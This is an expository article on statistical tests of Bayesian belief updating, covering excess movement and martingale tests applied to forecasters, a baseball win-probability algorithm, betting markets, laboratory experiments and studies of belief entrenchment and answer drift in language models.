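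The regression test is closely related to the measure of excess movement. Excess movement is −2 times the average of (q − 1/2) × (q′ − q), and the regression uses the same product with the sample's average belief in place of 1/2. If that average is near 1/2, a positive slope means too little movement and a negative slope means too much.

None of these tests requires a complete record. A forecaster who reports beliefs only every other day, or who never hears some of the news, still passes if they update correctly. Adding the outcome to the end of each record, as a final belief of 0 or 1, helps because otherwise someone could pass with beliefs that are consistent with each other but unrelated to events.

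### Which errors each test finds

Augenblick and Rabin describe four common biases by putting exponents into the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, and an α above 1 is a form of confirmation bias, because the agent exaggerates what it already believes. A β below 1 is underreaction to the signal, and a β above 1 is overreaction. The table applies each bias to a doctor with a prior of 1/5 and a trial that is right four times in five.

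| Updating | Belief after good or bad news | Average belief | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 or 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 0.67 or 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.20 or 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.023 | 0.098 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 0.33 or 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.80 or 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.138 | 0.098 |

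Base-rate neglect and overreaction make beliefs move too much relative to the uncertainty removed, while confirmation bias and underreaction make them move too little. An observer can use the last two columns to tell all four biases apart only if they know the Bayesian figures in the top row. Without those figures, they can see that a forecaster's beliefs move too much, but not whether base-rate neglect or overreaction is responsible.

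The tests miss some errors. If a doctor halves the change in her probability, her average belief after one trial still equals her prior, whereas halving the signal's effect on her log-odds, as in the table, shifts that average. The excess-movement test also misses any change that starts from 1/2, because Z is then zero. Someone who always moved from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass it, although the drift test would catch the error immediately.

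Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests on simulated beliefs that started at 1/2 and followed 100 signals, each 75 percent accurate. The table shows how often each test detected a problem in a sample of 100 such sequences. A perfect Bayesian would fail about 5 percent of the time.

| Departure from Bayes' rule | Excess movement | Autocorrelation | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
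| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Correct updating from a wrong prior (0.6) | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The excess-movement test is best at detecting the four biases because they all push beliefs toward or away from 1/2. But it needs enough data. With only ten sequences of signals that were right 95 percent of the time, it wrongly classified 35 percent of Bayesians as non-Bayesian.

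These tests can also detect errors by a forecaster who passes the more familiar test of calibration, which checks whether events given a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. Suppose a doctor starts from a prior of 1/2 and remembers only her latest trial, so she always reports a probability of 4/5 or 1/5. She is perfectly calibrated because each trial is right four times in five. But when she says 4/5, the next trial has only a 68 percent chance of being favourable, so her next belief averages 0.61. Her belief therefore changes predictably, and more trials never make her more certain.

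### What else can make a test fail

A doctor can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail the test of whether beliefs average back to the prior. Suppose she believes her trials are right 80 percent of the time, but they are right only 65 percent of the time. She moves to 1/2 after good news and 1/17 after bad news, as before, but good news now has probability 0.41, so her belief averages 0.24 instead of the prior of 0.2. An observer could not distinguish her from someone who knows the true accuracy and overreacts with β = 2.2. We therefore cannot tell from a failed test whether someone reasons badly or has a mistaken view of how signals arise.

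Measurement noise is another possible explanation. If each reported belief equals the true one plus an independent random error with variance σ², excess movement rises by 2σ² per change, because the errors add movement without reducing uncertainty. The errors also make the regression slope negative, because a report that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. This kind of noise can therefore make beliefs appear to move too much, but it cannot make them appear to move too little.

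Related events also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If a thousand forecasters follow the same election, the same scandal will surprise them all, so their records amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin published their test in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021. In their 2019 working paper, they applied it to three data sets, with these results.

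| | Forecasters | Baseball algorithm | Betfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded beliefs | 593,218 | 926,083 | 7,422,530 |
| Events | 291 | 11,753 | 286,257 |
| Squared movement divided by fall in uncertainty | 1.20 | 0.931 | 1.046 |

The 3,408 forecasters were volunteers from professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, who estimated the chances of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers paid them to take part but did not reward accuracy. For a Bayesian, the ratio of belief movement to the fall in uncertainty would be close to 1. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64 percent of them individually moved too much.

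Noise is unlikely to explain the excess movement, because a forecaster whose true belief was 50 percent would have to report figures spread over roughly 25 to 75 percent to produce a ratio of 1.20. The excess was also a stable trait. The correlation between a forecaster's excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23, and it was 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. If forecasters were Bayesians who understood their evidence, their excess in one half would not predict their excess in the other.

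The underlying error may still be small. In a simulation with 20 signals, an α of 0.95 raised the ratio to 1.14, and a β of 1.15 raised it to 1.16. The forecasters may have slightly neglected what they already knew, slightly overreacted to news, or believed the news was more reliable than it was.

The baseball algorithm, from the statistics website FanGraphs, recalculates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams in similar positions won past games. In one 2008 game, a home run raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8 to 59.6 percent. The algorithm's probabilities moved about 7 percent too little, a small deviation but far too large to be due to chance across so many games.

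Augenblick and Rabin suggest three causes. The game may have changed, so that a lead that used to win 90 percent of the time now always wins. There may be too few similar games, which makes the estimates noisy. Or the algorithm may ignore earlier information. Suppose it used only the current score, and teams leading 2–0 always won but teams leading 2–1 won three times in four. Its estimate for a team leading 2–0 would then fall predictably from 100 to 75 percent whenever the other team scored next. Noise and ignoring earlier scores in this way would both create too much movement, so only a change in the game fits the direction of the error.

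Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against each other at odds that move with demand. Augenblick and Rabin treated the odds during matches as probabilities and kept one transaction per minute. The ratio was 1.046. When they removed very small bets, it fell to 1.012 overall and ranged from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football.

A price combines many people's beliefs with their budgets and appetite for risk, so this tests whether the market as a whole behaves like one Bayesian. An average near 1 can also result from errors that cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin mention that prices overreacted early and underreacted later.

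### Experiments with a known answer

In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose the likelihoods, tell participants what they are, and compare every belief with the correct posterior. Agranov and Detkova made this comparison and found that people updated their beliefs too little.

Underreaction is common in such experiments, which seems to conflict with the evidence that forecasters revise their beliefs too much. One explanation is that the direction of the error depends on the strength of the signal. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. For example, someone who treated every trial as 65 percent accurate would overreact to one that was 55 percent accurate and underreact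 to one that was 80 percent accurate. The finding fits the Betfair prices, since an early play usually reveals little about who will win and a late one can reveal a lot.

Whether people underreact or overreact to a signal also depends on what they are asked to estimate. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same signals for two tasks. Participants underreacted when they inferred the underlying state but overreacted when they forecast future outcomes.

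No single belief about the state can produce both errors. After one favourable trial, a doctor should give the drug a 50 percent chance of working and the next trial a 50 percent chance of being favourable. If she underreacts and gives the drug only a 40 percent chance, her forecast for the next trial should be 44 percent. If she overreacts in that forecast and puts it above 50 percent, she contradicts her own opinion of the drug. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), the version published in *Econometrica*, attributes this inconsistency mainly to people using different rules of thumb for judging the state and forecasting the next signal.

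People can react to signals that contain no evidence. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, asked participants which of two states was true and showed them a series of random signals with known probabilities. Some signals favoured one state, while others were equally likely in both. The latter had a likelihood ratio of 1, so a Bayesian would have ignored them.

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the task. In the story version, one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and the uninformative signals were details of the investigation that named neither suspect. Another version used the same story but replaced those details with a message saying that there was no new information. In the urn version, participants saw coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, and white balls were uninformative because they were equally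 common in both. The table shows what happened after an uninformative signal and the share of participants whose answers best fitted a rule of going back to 1/2 after such signals.

| | Story | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs revised | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of change | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Participants who fit the reset rule | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

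Many participants in the story version returned to exactly 0.5, even if they had been confident before. They seem to have confused a clue that is equally likely under both suspects with evidence that both suspects are equally likely to be guilty. This is the most extreme form of base-rate neglect, α = 0, in which the prior odds drop out and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves even odds. A reset from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to squared movement and raises uncertainty by 0.09, so frequent resets would show up clearly in the excess-movement test.

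These participants knew the probabilities, and resets also occurred with the urns, so the resets probably don't arise only because readers of a detective story expect, perhaps reasonably, that every detail matters. In simulations by Albertazzi and colleagues, resets made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions. Someone could therefore keep an audience undecided with true but irrelevant details.

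Outside the laboratory, people rarely know how reliable a source is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026) studied this case with 377 Americans, who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. After each initial estimate, an "AI Assistant" told participants which answer was more likely, and they could revise their estimate. Half of them knew nothing about the assistant's accuracy.

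Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, participants hardly changed their minds when the recommendation confirmed a confident belief. They changed their minds most when it contradicted a confident belief, and less when they had been unsure. A fixed likelihood ratio would produce a different pattern. For example, a ratio of 4 raises an unsure belief of 1/3 to 2/3, but raises a belief of 0.02 only to about 0.08.

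This does not prove that the participants broke Bayes' rule. The assistant and the participant judged the same photograph, so their errors may have been related, and the strength of a recommendation could depend on what the participant had already seen. Kovach and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model that allows for these possibilities can fit almost any change in a belief that starts strictly between 0 and 1. The model still requires beliefs of exactly 0 or 1 to remain unchanged, which conflicts with the data. However, as in other experiments, some of those who reported 0 or 100 percent may have been very sure rather than certain.

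### Language models that reason without new evidence

A language model that works through a question step by step may favour one answer at the start and another at the end. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used the regression test in *Martingale Score* to check whether such changes are predictable in six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4.

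The models considered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, controversial claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its reviews. Either one model reasoned step by step, or two copies of it debated. The models received no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to argue only for their existing view. A separate GPT-4o judge assigned a probability after each step of the reasoning.

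The Martingale Score is the slope of the regression line for these steps. With a score of 0.1, if one belief is 0.5 higher than another, its next change will be 0.05 higher on average. A positive score therefore means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already favours, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Step-by-step reasoning scored positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type. The average score was about 0.04 for forecasting, 0.10 for the controversial claims and 0.06 for paper reviews. He and colleagues give 0.086 for the reviews, which matches the average with the minus signs removed. Instructions to think critically made little difference. Debate reduced entrenchment overall, and none of its 18 scores on forecasting questions was statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model.

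In forecasting, settings with scores further from zero also had larger squared errors. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of 0.25. The error was slightly below that when the score was near zero and above it when the score was 0.04. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish such a link for paper reviews.

These models received no new evidence while they reasoned. The martingale property can still apply, since Huttegger's argument for reflection covers someone who only plans to think a question over. But the recorded probabilities come from the judge, which is told to give its own assessment as an independent observer and sees the whole chain of reasoning before it rates each step. Suppose a model picks a side in its first sentence and then lists arguments for it. If each argument swayed the judge a little more, even though the judge could have predicted those arguments, the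 score would be positive whatever the model believed.

He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-4o, but all the judges could be swayed in the same way. Independent noise in the ratings would push the scores below zero, so it is not the explanation.

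Molavi's theorem shows that Bayesians who are wrong about how signals arise can have posteriors that do not average to the prior. This conflicts with He and colleagues' statement that Molavi showed the martingale property to be the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. Passing the test does not make an agent Bayesian either, since a model whose beliefs never changed would score zero. A positive score is evidence of predictable changes in belief, but calling those changes irrational requires a further assumption.

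### Language models that repeat their answers

In *From Drift to Coherence* (ICML), Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Because there are only a few possible answers, they can read the exact probability of each from the model's output before the model chooses, so they don't need a judge.

This tests beliefs conditioned on the model's own answers. It is like a person with a beta prior inventing coin tosses by drawing from her own predictions. With h = 1 and t = 4, she gives heads a probability of 1/5. An invented head raises this to 1/3 and an invented tail lowers it to 1/6, so the average, weighted by her predictions, is still 1/5. Her predictions are consistent with each other, but she has learned nothing about the coin. Similarly, passing or failing this test doesn't show how a model responds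 to real evidence.

According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work had found that language models violate the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. They tested two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on questions from CommonsenseQA, AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU, which are standard question sets. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. A Bayesian's average probabilities would have stayed level from the start. A level average is necessary for a martingale but does not prove that the later answers form one, because individual sequences could still move predictably in opposite directions and cancel out.

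Asking the model the question several times separately and putting those "seed" answers at the beginning of the sequence reduced the drift. Training the model further so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced it. The training used only CommonsenseQA questions, but drift also fell on the other two sets. The table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

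| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Five seeds and further training | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model's answers settled on probabilities that were much less accurate than its first response to a plain question. Seeds restored the accuracy but made calibration worse on this set, while further training improved calibration. The order was different on TinyMMLU, where calibration error was 0.246 when the model answered once, 0.128 with five seeds, and 0.157 with five seeds and training. Kim and colleagues conclude that less drift does not guarantee better calibration.
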